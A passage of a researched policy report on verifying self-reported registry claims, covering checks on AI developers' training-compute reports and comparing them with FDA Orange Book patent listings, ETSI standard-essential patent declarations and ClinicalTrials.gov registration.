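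A regulator can also roughly convert spending into operations. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, the example's 216 million chip-hours would cost $432 million. The $100 million in Lieu's bill would buy 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations at 40 per cent utilisation. If the price fell to $1, the same money would buy 1.4 × 10^26 operations. A dollar threshold therefore rises automatically in operations as computing gets cheaper, which partly answers the complaint that compute thresholds become outdated. However, officials and companies would argue about which price to use.

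Electricity use is harder to hide than paperwork because a utility meters it. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling roughly double that. The example's cluster would therefore need about 140 megawatts and use about 300 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. A company that claimed to own only 10,000 chips could not account for that much electricity.

Public figures on data-centre power may improve under a House bill that would require yearly environmental reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts. The Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). But 50 megawatts supports about 36,000 H100s, which could complete 10^26 operations in 12 weeks, so a data centre just below the threshold could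 host a training run of reportable size. A yearly total would also not separate training from answering customers' queries.

Only the developer's logs can do that. Training software normally records each step, including how many tokens it processed and how quickly the model was improving. In the example, the log might show 500,000 steps of 100 million tokens each, which over 90 days works out to about 15.6 seconds per step. An official can compare the log's timestamps with the chip-hours and the power meter. Anyone inventing a log afterwards would have to get all of this right, including the small irregularities caused by crashes and restarts.

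The developer still controls the logs. One inexpensive safeguard is to require it to send the regulator a hash of them every week during training. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the fingerprint. The regulator wouldn't see the logs' contents, but the developer couldn't change them later without detection. The regulator still couldn't tell from the hashes whether the logs were false from the start or left out a second cluster.

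### Proving a training run

Researchers have tried to replace trust in logs with technical proof. The best-known early design is Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each AI chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a training transcript containing the data, settings and regular saved copies of the model. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show where each belonged in the transcript. They would then rerun short stretches of training to confirm that one saved copy led to the next. To stop developers using unregistered chips, governments would also track chips from the factory onward.

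Random sampling needs far fewer samples to detect a large lie than a small one. If a company performed 3 × 10^26 operations but reported 10^26, it would have to leave two-thirds of its chip-time out of the transcript. Three random fingerprints would then have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one that the company could not explain. If it performed 1.05 × 10^26 operations but reported 0.98 × 10^26, inspectors would need 44 fingerprints for a 95 per cent chance. These odds assume that inspectors can sample every chip the company uses, which is the hardest condition to meet.

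*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) builds on the transcript by introducing the "proof of training data". The developer commits in advance to the random numbers that will determine the order of the data, so that it cannot choose a convenient order afterwards. The verifier also checks whether the model does better on a given passage for a short time, as models do with text they have just seen. This helps to show whether the passage was in the training data at that point. In experiments on small language models, the method caught every attack then known from earlier work on such proofs, but it might not catch new ones.

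Repeating part of the training can produce slightly different weights even when the developer has been honest, because computers round their results and two types of chip may add the same numbers in a different order. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to prevent this. The developer trains at higher precision than it needs and records how it rounded numbers that could round either way, and the auditor rounds them the same way. This method reproduced training exactly across different types of chip, but the largest model tested was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters.

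*Verde* (2025), from the computing company Gensyn, controls the order of the arithmetic so that different chips produce identical results. Two or more providers run the same job, and if their answers differ, a referee narrows the dispute to a single operation and recalculates only that. The referee does little computation, but the full job has to run at least twice. That may suit a customer checking a modest fine-tuning job on rented machines, but no regulator could ask a developer to pay for a frontier training run twice.

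Spot checks are cheaper, but repeating even 1 per cent of the example run would take 1,000 H100s for 90 days. A regulator the size of New York's office could not easily buy that many, but it could supervise the repeat on the developer's machines if it could verify that those machines were doing what they appeared to do.

A cryptographic proof could let a regulator check a training run without repeating it or seeing the model or data, but producing one takes far too long at present. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues built such a system, Kaizen, in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). For an image model with 10 million parameters, the developer needed 15 minutes to produce the proof for each training step, though a verifier could check it in 130 milliseconds. At that rate, proving the example's 500,000 steps would take 14 years, even before accounting for the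 example model being 100,000 times larger than the image model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 review by Baker and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, describes six approaches that could back each other up, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and whistleblower programmes. According to the review, many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent. A regulator could begin with the human approaches, such as whistleblower programmes, because they need the least new technology.

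The industry has started to adopt one narrow measure, location checks on chips. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026, under pressure over chips reaching China, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Location checks help detect hidden clusters, because an inspector can compare the chips in a building with the chips that should be there. They do not reveal what a chip is computing. Even a perfect proof of training would not show that the model a company sells is the one it trained.

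### Estimates from outside

The public can't see any of these records and relies mostly on estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps the best-known database of these estimates. Epoch uses the first formula when a developer publishes parameters and tokens, and the second when it publishes chips and training time. When a developer discloses too little for either formula, Epoch infers compute from hints such as the size of a known cluster or the model's scores on standard tests.

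Governments use these estimates too. In 2024, Commerce cited Epoch in its Federal Register draft to support the claim that its threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The bureau had already surveyed the developers itself, but it presumably could not quote their confidential answers.

Epoch expects its "confident" compute estimates to be within a factor of about 3 of the truth, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of about 30, each with 90 per cent probability. Even a confident estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 therefore has a range of 5 × 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^26, so the model could be above or below New York's threshold. A speculative estimate of the same size would have a range of 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^27.

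The estimates are least reliable for the models that are most important for a registry to cover. Llama 3.1's compute is easy to estimate because Meta published its figures. Leading developers of closed models have mostly stopped doing so, and there appear to be no comparable public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. The growth of reinforcement learning makes estimation harder, because developers rarely disclose how much of it they do. Test scores are also a poorer guide to compute than they used to be. Epoch argued in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker OpenAI model.

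Outside estimates are still useful for deciding which companies to question. If Epoch estimates an unregistered company's model at 5 × 10^26 and grades the estimate as confident, even the low end of the range is above 10^26, so an official has good reason to request chip-hours and logs. An estimate near the threshold justifies a polite inquiry at most. To fine a company for misreporting, the regulator would need the company's records, which New York does not yet require companies to file.

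## The Orange Book: drug patents listed by manufacturers

A regulator that can't check a company's claims can still make the company swear to them, as the FDA does with drug patents. The FDA's Orange Book, formally *Approved Drug Products with Therapeutic Equivalence Evaluations*, lists the medicines the agency has approved, shows which ones it considers equivalent, and gives the patents that manufacturers have submitted for each. The FDA reviews clinical trials before it approves a drug, but it takes the manufacturer's word for the patent entries. Even so, a listed patent can help keep a competitor off the market for two and a half years before any court has examined it.

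### One patent, from form to lawsuit

One of these patents, US Patent No. 9,463,289, covers the dose counter in an asthma inhaler that the drug company Teva sold as ProAir HFA until 2022. The counter shows how many puffs remain. The FDA approved the inhaler in October 2004, years before Teva obtained the patent, according to Judge Prost (2024) in *Teva Branded Pharmaceutical Products R&D, Inc. v. Amneal Pharmaceuticals of New York*.

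When a company gets a new patent on an approved drug, it has 30 days to report the patent to the FDA on a form. *Submission of patent information*, a regulation in the government's online code of rules (the eCFR), allows three kinds of patent: those on the active ingredient, the finished product, and an approved method of using it. It excludes patents on packaging and manufacturing processes. Whoever signs the form must declare "under penalty of perjury" that it is accurate and complies with the regulation. The FDA then publishes the patent's number and expiry date.

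Officials check that the form is complete. They reject it if the company's own answers show that the patent is ineligible, and the company has 15 days to correct any errors. But in draft guidance from June 2026, the FDA (2026) tells companies not to send a copy of the patent. The common mistakes it describes are clerical, such as a foreign company failing to name an American agent.

The entry matters when another company wants to sell a generic, a copy with the same active ingredient. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 spares generic makers from repeating the original clinical trials if they show that the copy is bioequivalent, which roughly means it delivers the same amount of the drug to the body at the same rate. In exchange, the generic maker must take a position on each patent listed for the original drug. It can agree to wait until the patent expires, or certify that the patent is invalid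 or that its own product won't infringe it.

Amneal, a generic maker, challenged all nine patents that Teva had listed for ProAir, and sent Teva notice on 24 August 2023. If a patent owner sues within 45 days of receiving such a notice, the FDA is automatically barred from approving the generic for 30 months. Teva sued over six of the patents, later reduced to five. By Amneal's account this triggered the stay, which would have run until about the end of February 2026. The patent owner doesn't have to prove anything for a stay to begin, though a court can end it early by ruling for the generic maker.

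### Why the stay rewards listing too much

The owner of an unlisted patent can also sue. But to keep the generic off the market during the case, it must persuade a judge to issue an injunction, which normally requires showing that it will probably win. A company with a listed patent gets the same delay by filling in a form and suing on time.

Suppose generic competition would cost a manufacturer $200 million a year in profit, and the FDA would need a year to review the generic anyway. The stay then adds 18 months of protection, worth $300 million. If the lawsuit costs $10 million, the company comes out ahead even if it is certain to lose in the end. Listing a doubtful patent would break even with only a 1 in 30 chance of getting the full delay. These figures are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them, because a successful drug's sales are usually much larger than the legal fees.

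Judge Prost acknowledged the incentive and cited a Supreme Court finding that some companies were already exploiting it in the late 1990s. At that time a company could also list another patent after a generic maker had applied, to start another stay. In 2003 Congress limited the stay to patents submitted before the generic application. This stopped most repeated stays, but it gave companies a reason to list every patent they could as early as possible.

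The oath is a weaker deterrent than it looks because perjury requires a false statement that the signer doesn't believe, and a company with a plausible reading of an unclear rule can sign in good faith. The rules on devices were unclear for a long time. IPWatchdog's *FTC Renews Campaign to Remove ‘Junk’ Inhaler and Device Patents* (2025) complains that drug companies had asked for guidance for decades. The complaint has some merit, but a company that lists every doubtful patent has also chosen the most profitable reading of the rules.

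### An agency that publishes but does not judge

The FDA calls its role in listing patents "ministerial", meaning it follows a set procedure without exercising judgement. In 1994 it said it had neither the resources nor the expertise to review the patents for accuracy and relevance. Two drug companies sued over its refusal to review them, but federal appeals courts upheld the agency's position in 2002 and 2003.

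Anybody can dispute an entry by writing to the FDA, which forwards the complaint to the company. The company then has 30 days to withdraw the entry, amend it, or confirm it under oath. If the company confirms it, the FDA leaves it unchanged. Meanwhile, generic makers must continue to treat the disputed patent as listed. Citeline's *FDA's Orange Book Dispute Resolution Process May Grow Teeth*, written when the first large federal challenge began in 2023, counted more than 60 disputes over the previous six years. That is only about ten a year for a list covering thousands of medicines, probably because complainants have so little chance of changing an entry.

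A generic maker has a stronger remedy in court. Until 2003 it could not force a company to remove a patent from the list. Congress then allowed a generic maker sued by a patent owner to file a counterclaim asking for the entry to be corrected or deleted. Only a company that has already prepared a generic, challenged the patent and been sued can do this. A hospital paying too much for inhalers can't, and neither can a company that looked at the list and decided not to develop a generic.

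A patent may stay on the list for a time even after a successful challenge. The first generic maker to challenge a patent can earn 180 days without competition from other generics that also challenged it. To protect this reward, the FDA keeps the patent on the list while a first challenger is still eligible, even if the company that listed it has withdrawn it.

### Is a dose counter a drug?

Amneal used the counterclaim against Teva's five patents. A federal court in New Jersey ordered their removal in June 2024, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for American patent cases, upheld the order that December. By law, a listed product patent must claim "the drug" that the FDA approved. A patent's claims are the numbered paragraphs that define the invention, and none of the claims in Teva's five patents required the inhaler to contain any particular drug.

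Teva's main argument was that a patent claims any product that would infringe it. Making ProAir without permission would infringe the dose-counter patents, so on this view those patents claimed ProAir. Judge Prost replied that the statute makes infringement and claiming separate requirements, and that Teva's reading would make the second redundant. At the hearing, the judges had asked about a patent on an improved steering wheel. A car fitted with the wheel would infringe the patent, but the patent wouldn't have to explain how to build a car, because the invention is the wheel.

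Teva also relied on a broad legal definition of "drug" that includes components of a medical product. The court rejected this argument too, because the same statute regulates drugs and devices separately. The FDA approves an inhaler through the drug route because the medicine inside produces the main effect, but that doesn't make the plastic parts drugs. The court concluded that a patent must claim at least the active ingredient to be listed.

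The court's reading is persuasive, particularly on the steering wheel, and it produced a test that a patent lawyer could apply in an afternoon with the patent in hand. But reaching that test took almost 16 months from Amneal's notice. Teva then asked the court to suspend the removal order while it sought an appeal to the Supreme Court, and the court refused in March 2025, according to Law360's *Teva Branded Pharmaceutical Products R&D, Inc. v. Amneal Pharmaceuticals of New York*. By then more than 18 of the 30 months had passed.

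### The Federal Trade Commission's challenges

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, had begun using the FDA's dispute procedure on a large scale in November 2023. Unlike most complainants, it can follow a letter with a lawsuit. The table shows the FTC's three rounds of letters. Some figures are for patents and others for listings, which differ because one patent can be listed under several products.

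| Round | What the FTC disputed | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | More than 100 patents held by 10 companies | Some withdrew patents |
| April 2024 | More than 300 listings | None had withdrawn any by mid-2024 |
| May 2025 | More than 200 listings for 17 products | Teva asked to remove more than 200, and others withdrew most of theirs |

The figures for the first two rounds come from the O'Neill Institute's *Recent Developments in Orange Book Litigation*. The FTC says the two rounds led companies to withdraw patents for 22 products, but doesn't give the number of patents. FDA Law Blog's *Here FTC Goes Again on Its Own* reports this as about 22 patents out of 100, which seems to be a misreading.

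The second round shows that a letter alone can achieve little. *The FTC Strikes Out*, a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, found that the companies swore again that their patents belonged on the list, including some that had withdrawn patents only months earlier, after the first round.

The December 2024 ruling bound Teva on only five patents. Its reasoning covered many others, but no official had the job of applying it to the rest of the Orange Book, so the FTC wrote again in May 2025 to Novartis, Amphastar, Mylan Specialty, Covis and three Teva companies. By then an appeals court had interpreted the law, and the FTC could sue companies that ignored that interpretation. This time the letters led to removals, which the FTC said in a later, undated announcement would open the way to competition for more than 30 asthma, diabetes and lung drugs and adrenaline injectors.

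These numbers do not give an error rate for the Orange Book, because the FTC chose its targets, mostly patents on devices, and did not sample the rest. Companies may also withdraw a patent from the list because it is no longer worth defending. But several hundred doubtful entries stayed on a public, official list for years, which is strong evidence that publication alone does not keep a list accurate.

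The FDA has not taken on the job since. Mondaq's *FDA Issues New Guidance For Submitting Patent Information* (2026) notes that the draft guidance of June 2026, open for comment until 14 August, covers how to complete the forms but not the harder question of which patents are eligible.

### What a list of AI safety patents could do

An AI regulator could keep a similar list of patents on methods that make models safer, such as ways to detect requests for help with weapons or to stop an agent from exceeding its permissions. The registry designs by Hadfield and by McKernon and colleagues include no patent information, so anyone proposing such a list would first have to decide its purpose.

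For some risky medicines, the FDA requires the manufacturer to run a safety programme, which may control who can prescribe or receive the drug. Jazz Pharmaceuticals patented a system of this kind for its narcolepsy drug and listed the patent in the Orange Book, which gave the company a way to delay competitors. A court ordered the patent's removal from the Orange Book because it claimed a system rather than a method of using the drug, according to FDLI's *Jazz Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Avadel CNS Pharmaceuticals, LLC*.

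An AI law could create the same problem if a regulator required a particular method of monitoring agents and one laboratory owned a patent on it. The other laboratories would have to buy a licence, find another method, or break either patent law or the AI law. Small developers would have the least power to negotiate. Officials would want to know about the patent before they wrote the rule.

How often this would happen depends on how many of their AI safety methods companies patent, and many of the best-known methods are in published papers. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described how to train models from human preferences, and in 2022 Anthropic published its "constitutional" method, in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles. American law gives inventors a year after publishing to apply for a patent, but publication generally prevents anyone else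 from patenting the same method later.

Companies keep other methods secret, for good reasons. A patent must explain how the invention works, and explaining a filter against bioweapons questions in detail would help people get past it. Patents on training methods are also hard to enforce, because the owner can't see what happens inside a competitor's data centre, whereas a drug company can buy a rival's pill and analyse it. American courts have also been sceptical of software patents since 2014, when the Supreme Court held that an abstract idea doesn't become patentable just because it is carried out on a computer.

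Some AI safety methods are certainly patented, but counting the patents would be difficult. Patent offices sort inventions mainly by technique, so someone would first have to decide which ones concern safety. Most applications also stay confidential for 18 months, so a method could spread through the industry before its patent appears on any list.

### What listing would have to do

A list needs some legal effect, or companies have little reason to keep their entries accurate. But copying the Orange Book's stay would be a serious mistake, because a laboratory could delay a competitor's model for up to 30 months by alleging that the competitor had copied a safety method. Thirty months before November 2026, OpenAI had not yet released o1, so a model held back that long would be several generations old. Developers would also avoid any safety method that might be on the list, even though the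 regulator wants them to use such methods.

It would be safer if each owner that listed a patent promised to license it to others for safety purposes, free or at a reasonable price. Companies would then be tempted to list too little. They could list worthless patents for praise and leave out any that might earn money.

Congress could deal with that by providing that an owner who fails to list a patent in time loses the right to enforce it against companies following a safety rule. Owners would probably respond by listing everything, as drug companies did, and some might demand compensation for the lost right. Requiring owners to license every patent they list would restrain them somewhat, but a company that expects to collect fees may still want to list many patents.

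Drug companies already contribute to one patent list that has no legal effect. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, launched the list, Pat-INFORMED, with the industry in 2018. A health ministry or other public buyer can look up a drug and see which patents its manufacturer reports in that country before deciding whether to buy a generic. Companies take part voluntarily and supply the information themselves. Because an entry can't block a competitor, they have much less reason to list patents that don't belong than they do with the Orange Book, though they can still leave patents out.

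The AI version would have a smaller audience. A hospital buying a chatbot doesn't particularly need to know who owns a patent on its safety filter. The likely readers are officials drafting rules and small developers that want to know whether they can use a method freely. A voluntary list might be enough for them, and it would be cheap. The main danger is that customers could mistake an entry for an endorsement. A patent shows that a company has invented something, but it doesn't show that the method works or that the company's own models use it.

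### Who would decide what counts as safety

Orange Book listings can be compared with a particular product that the FDA has approved, with a named active ingredient that a patent either claims or doesn't. Even so, whether patents on dose counters could be listed remained unsettled for decades. "Safety-relevant" is a much vaguer criterion. Training a model from human preferences makes it less likely to give dangerous answers, but also more pleasant to use and easier to sell, so a company could honestly describe a patent on this training as a safety patent or as an ordinary commercial one.

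Letting owners decide which patents to list would repeat the FDA's arrangement. A safety agency such as New York's DIGIT might understand the methods but would need patent lawyers to read the claims. A patent office has those lawyers but no special knowledge of which precautions matter. Competitors could challenge entries, as Amneal did, but only if the law gave them that right and an entry cost them enough to justify a lawsuit, so a purely informative list would draw hardly any challenges.

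The decision becomes easier if the list is tied to a specific rule. A regulator could publish a draft safety requirement and ask patent owners to declare, within a few months, any patent that a developer would need in order to comply. Each owner would have to name the relevant claim and the part of the rule it covers. Officials would then compare the patent with the rule, and wouldn't need a general theory of AI safety. The comparison would still take technical work, as telecoms companies have found with patents on mobile-phone standards.

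A list of this kind would be short, and for many rules empty, which seems about right for a field that publishes so many of its methods. A permanent register of every patent that somebody considers relevant to AI safety would take more work to check and would mostly contain methods that officials could already read about in papers.

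## Standard-essential patents: declarations by competitors at ETSI

Since the 1990s, telecoms companies have declared which of their patents a manufacturer would need to use to build products such as 4G phones. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which helps write the mobile-phone standards, keeps the list. It is a close comparison for an AI registry because competing companies file the entries, and many of the patents cover methods that a device carries out in software. The declarations should be easier to check than AI filings, because an outsider can compare the public patents with the public standards, but nobody outside the laboratory can compare a secret model with its filing.

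### What makes a patent essential

A technical standard is a shared specification that lets products from different manufacturers work together. 4G phones follow one called LTE, which prescribes, for example, how a phone first contacts a mast. The phone sends a short signal, and the mast replies with a timing correction so that the phone's transmissions arrive in step with those from other phones. A patent on this exchange would be standard-essential, because nobody could make an LTE phone without using the patented method, and every phone maker would need a licence.

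ETSI's definition of an essential patent depends on whether an alternative is technically possible, whatever it costs. If a phone could comply with LTE by using an unpatented method, the patent is not essential. If all the possible methods are patented, all those patents count as essential.

ETSI's members must make reasonable efforts to report any essential patents they become aware of, but they don't have to search for them. Owners also normally promise to license the patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. An owner that refused to license could block the whole standard, so ETSI wants this promise early, before the standard is final, while engineers can still design around the patent. *Pilot Study for Essentiality Assessment of Standard Essential Patents* (Bekkers, Henkel et al., 2020) points out that failing to declare an essential patent is a serious problem for this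 purpose, while declaring one that isn't essential does no harm.

The list has grown accordingly, and around 2019 it held about 25,000 patent families for the 2G to 5G standards. A family is the group of patents on one invention in different countries. Six of the 148 companies and organisations that had declared patents accounted for more than half of the families.

### Why companies declare too much

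Declaring a patent takes little effort. A company can upload many patents in a single file, according to ETSI's *IPR FAQs* (2022), and doesn't have to prove that any of them is essential. The form has an optional field for the part of the standard that the patent covers. By November 2019, companies had filled it in for only 23 per cent of declarations.

Not declaring a patent is riskier, because an American appeals court held in *Core Wireless* that a company may lose the right to enforce a patent it fails to disclose to ETSI in time. JD Supra's *Disclosures And Enforceability Of Standard-Essential Patents (Part 6 of 7)* criticises the ruling's factual basis and argues that the decision encouraged companies to declare earlier and more broadly.

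Early declarations are often wrong for innocent reasons. A company may declare a patent application while engineers are still drafting the standard. The engineers may then choose a different method, or the patent office may grant a narrower patent than the company requested. Bekkers and colleagues estimate that more than half of the declared patent families might no longer seem potentially essential even to their owners.

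Declaring more patents can also earn a company more money. Courts and negotiators sometimes set royalties "top-down", by deciding what all the essential patents on a standard are worth together and giving each owner a share based on its number of patents. Suppose phone makers pay a total of $20 a phone, and one company owns 500 of the 5,000 patents. Its share is $2. If it declares another 500 doubtful patents and nobody checks them, it has 1,000 of 5,500, and its share rises to $3.64. If its competitors then double their own lists, its share falls back to $2. No company has gained, but any company that then removed its doubtful patents would lose money.

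Careful negotiators discount raw counts of declared patents, but small companies may lack the expertise to do so. According to JD Supra's *THE EU COMMISSION'S POLICY ON DISCLOSURES OF ESSENTIAL PATENTS*, companies told the European Commission that declarations create a "presumption of essentiality", which a business seeking a licence then has to overcome. An AI registry could create the same incentive if customers or officials compared developers by the number of safety measures they listed.

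Patent owners occasionally have an incentive to argue that a patent is not essential. Innovatio, which sued coffee shops, hotels and other businesses over their use of Wi-Fi, argued that only 276 of its 444 patent claims were essential. The promise to license on fair terms would not have applied to the other 168, so it could have charged more for them. The court held in 2013 that all 444 were essential.

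ETSI has not checked whether the declared patents are relevant to its standards and "cannot confirm, or deny" that they are essential (ETSI, 2026). Its list is therefore a record of unverified declarations, like the patent entries in the Orange Book, but an ETSI declaration does not automatically delay a competitor's product.

### How many declared patents are essential

Published estimates of the share of declared patents that are essential vary widely. Bekkers and colleagues cite one study that found 20 per cent, another that found 35 per cent, and two that found about 56 per cent. The studies covered different standards and periods, and most did not test their results against a reliable benchmark.

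Two court cases from 2017 show the methods more clearly. In England, Unwired Planet, which had bought patents from Ericsson, sought royalties from Huawei. In California, the phone maker TCL asked a court to set the rate it should pay Ericsson. Each assessment started from ETSI's list and removed duplicates, expired patents and some other entries.

| Assessment | Families examined | Time per family | Share judged essential | Judge's figure |
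|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's experts | 7,077 for LTE | About 30 minutes | 35.8% | 26.2% |
| Unwired Planet's expert | 68 from two large owners | 5–6 hours | 13.9% | 26.2% |
| TCL's experts | 2,600 sampled from the 15 largest owners, for 2G to 4G | About 20 minutes | 44.5% (US patents) | 39.4% |

Each estimate suited the side that paid for it. A company paying royalties wants the total number of essential patents to be high, because that makes the patent owner's share smaller, while the owner wants the total to be low. The English judge accepted both analyses as reasonable attempts at a difficult task, but he thought Huawei's experts had leaned towards including patents and that Unwired Planet's total was much too low. He chose a total roughly halfway between theirs. An appeals court later set aside the California judgment because Ericsson had been denied a jury, and did not rule on the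 numbers.

The assessments that took less time also found more essential patents. This may be partly because hurried assessors count a patent as essential unless they see a clear reason to exclude it, which was the explicit rule for Huawei's experts. But the samples and methods differed too much to tell how much of the gap is due to time.

Unwired Planet's expert also estimated one large owner's rate at no more than 9.4 per cent and the other's at no more than 15.9 per cent. If those figures are even roughly right, a simple count of declarations favours the less careful company, and applying the same average discount to every company doesn't correct that.

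### Why experts disagree

Deciding whether a patent is essential can take much judgement. The patent and the standard use different vocabulary, so an expert has to decide whether a "control message" in one is the "indicator" in the other. A broad reading may make the patent match the standard but also cover older inventions, in which case the patent office should never have granted it. Experts then disagree over whether to call the patent essential but invalid, or not essential.

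The assessor also needs to know whether engineers could have complied with the standard without using the patented invention. Optional features make essentiality harder to judge, as do patents that matter only to one kind of equipment. Huawei's experts judged 35.8 per cent of the LTE patent families essential overall, but only 26.3 per cent essential for handsets.

Showing that a patent is not essential is harder than showing that it is. An assessor can stop after finding a match, but one who finds none may still have dozens of patent claims and a huge number of pages of standards to read, and has to give up at some point. Bekkers and colleagues therefore distinguish between "not found to be essential" and "found not to be essential". They mention a case in which senior experts reached different conclusions about the same patent, and the judge called it one where "reasonable people can differ".

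### The Commission's pilot study

The European Commission paid Bekkers and colleagues to find out whether independent experts could check these patents on a large scale. The researchers recruited 28 assessors, including examiners from six European patent offices, patent attorneys and academic engineers. They made 205 checks of 45 patents related to 3G and 4G, spending about seven hours on each. The researchers removed the names of owners and inventors, and did not tell the assessors that their answers would be compared with a benchmark.

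The researchers used the decisions of patent pools as the benchmark. In a pool, several owners license their patents together and pay outside specialists to check each one. Pools had accepted about half of the patents in the experiment. The others had been rejected or, as far as the researchers could tell, belonged to pool members but had not been included.

Patent examiners got the best results when they had a claim chart, in which the patent owner matches each element of the patent to a passage in the standard. They agreed with the pool in 32 of 38 checks, or 84 per cent, and took 5.9 hours on average. Examiners using the same definition of essentiality without a chart took longer and agreed in only 63 per cent of checks. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to match each safety claim to the test result or record that supports it. However, the owner writes the chart and wants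 the patent to be found essential, so the assessor has to read it sceptically.

The 84 per cent figure measures agreement and does not prove accuracy, because pools can make mistakes and have some reason to accept a member's doubtful patent. With only 38 checks, chance alone could also move the figure by about ten points in either direction.

The researchers' exclusions inflate the overall results, but not the 84 per cent figure. They dropped 22 checks on five patents because the assessors had mostly disagreed with the presumed pool decision. This was reasonable, since the owners might never have offered those patents to a pool, but restoring the checks would lower overall agreement from about 73 per cent to roughly two-thirds.

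More worryingly, the examiners were more prone to wrongly approve patents than to wrongly reject them. Across all checks, with and without charts, they rejected 17 per cent of the patents that a pool had accepted, but approved 38 per cent of those outside the pool. If 30 per cent of a declared list were truly essential, assessors with those error rates would approve about 51 per cent of it. The experiment included some unusually difficult rejected patents, so the real distortion would probably be smaller, but a list that is mostly wrong can still contain many wrong entries after checking.

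Bekkers and colleagues measured their own checks in hours and gave prices only for existing schemes. Most commercial and courtroom assessments cost between €300 and €1,000 per patent, but some cost as much as €9,000. Pools spend between €5,000 and €10,000. If an examiner's time cost €150 an hour, a check of 5.9 hours would cost just under €900.

The researchers estimated that checking one patent from each of the about 11,000 relevant families on ETSI's list would take 72 person-years. At patent-pool prices, the checks would cost between €55 million and €110 million. The researchers favoured a cheaper design, in which owners would pay for checks on patents they chose to submit and assessors would sample the declarations of companies that did not take part. This would take about 13 person-years if owners of half the declared patents took part.

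That may overestimate demand. Japan's patent office already offered an official opinion on whether a patent was essential, but no company had used the service by March 2020. Its strict conditions probably put companies off, as did its limit of one patent per opinion, since licence negotiations usually cover hundreds.

### The official register that the EU withdrew

In April 2023 the Commission proposed a compulsory system. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Withdraws Proposal For SEP Regulation*, owners would have had to enter their essential patents in a public register and go through an out-of-court process to determine a fair royalty before they could sue anyone for infringement. Experts would have checked a selection of the registered patents each year. Neither the checks nor the royalty finding would have been binding.

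The proposal would have replaced simple deposit with a substantive check of a sample of patents. It would still have encouraged companies to register too many, because they could not have enforced a patent they left off the register, and registering a doubtful one risked only a non-binding negative finding. That finding could still have hurt the owner in negotiations, particularly if buyers used it to discount the rest of its patents.

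Companies that build products to the standards, including phone and car makers, mostly supported the proposal. Their lobby group, the Fair Standards Alliance, argued that patent owners know far more than the businesses they charge, and that more openness would correct the imbalance. The wide range of estimates in the court cases supports this argument. If Huawei needed experts to examine thousands of patent families, a small manufacturer has little hope of checking a demand on its own.

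Patent holders said the system would add cost and delay. Mattia Fogliacco, president of the pool operator Sisvel, argued that it could hurt the small businesses it was meant to help, because patent owners would pursue them to protect their margins or spend less on research for new standards. Nokia supported the aim of transparency but wanted a global standards body such as ETSI to do the work. ETSI knows the standards better than the EU Intellectual Property Office, which would have run the register but handles trademarks and designs, not patents. However, ETSI's members include the companies whose declarations need checking, and it has so far declined to check them.

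Some of the critics were not patent holders. Aera's *The European Commission Withdraws Controversial SEP Regulation* (2025) reports that Judge Rian Kalden questioned whether there was a problem serious enough to justify the proposal. That objection is fair against the royalty process but weaker against the checks, because courts had already found the raw list unreliable.

The European Parliament approved the proposal in February 2024, but national governments did not agree on a position. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that July.

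Parliament sued in November 2025. It argues that the Commission ended the legislative process without good evidence and failed to explain its reasons, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 14 November 2025* (2026). Euronews (2025) reported that members voted 334 to 294 to support the case.

A separate case concerns the Commission's internal documents explaining the withdrawal, which Tiemo Wölken, one of Parliament's negotiators, had requested. The Commission had announced the withdrawal on the day its president met US Vice-President JD Vance in Paris. It said it had only one relevant internal document, the minutes of a private meeting, and refused to release it. At a hearing in November 2026, Wölken's lawyer called it unbelievable that there were no emails, while the Commission said Wölken's request had not been specific enough. Capital's *Comisia Europeană,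 acuzată că ascunde documente legate de retragerea unei legi* notes that nobody has produced evidence that Vance caused the withdrawal.

Parliament's own case is still undecided. ip fray's *CJEU publishes European Parliament’s suit against European Commission’s decision to withdraw SEP* expects no ruling before 2027, and points out that even if the Commission lost, the proposal would not be ready for governments to adopt. Matt Pinney, a patent lawyer quoted in Marks & Clerk's *M&C In The News* (2026), thinks an EU law is unlikely soon because the disagreements that blocked the proposal remain.

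## ClinicalTrials.gov: studies registered before their results are known

Studies are supposed to be entered in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of medical studies, before anyone knows whether the results will please the study's funder. Companies that list patents with the FDA or ETSI, by contrast, already know what they own and what a listing might earn them. The National Library of Medicine (NLM) opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. By July 2024 it held more than 500,000 studies, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, though the law on reporting results covers only a minority of them.

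### The missing trials

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, tested its antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents. The drug did not help them, and it increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The company concealed these results, according to *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, an Undark article reprinted by The Good Men Project. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit over the results (Sim and Detmer, 2005, *Beyond Trial Registration*).

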